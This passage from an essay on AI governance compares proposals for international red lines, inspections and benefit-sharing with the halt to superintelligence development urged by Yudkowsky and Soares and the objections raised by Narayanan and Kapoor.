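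Rival countries would also have to trust each other to respect the lines, which probably requires inspections. Tan warns that inspections could backfire late in a race. A country that learned its rival was close to success might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the benefits, so that coming second would be less harmful.

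Yudkowsky and Soares would reject much of this compromise. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence because they do not believe anyone could learn to build it safely by correcting mistakes along the way. Their red line would come much earlier and prohibit some research long before a system had done anything dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would object from the other side, because they think restricting who can develop AI concentrates it in a few hands and makes society less resilient.
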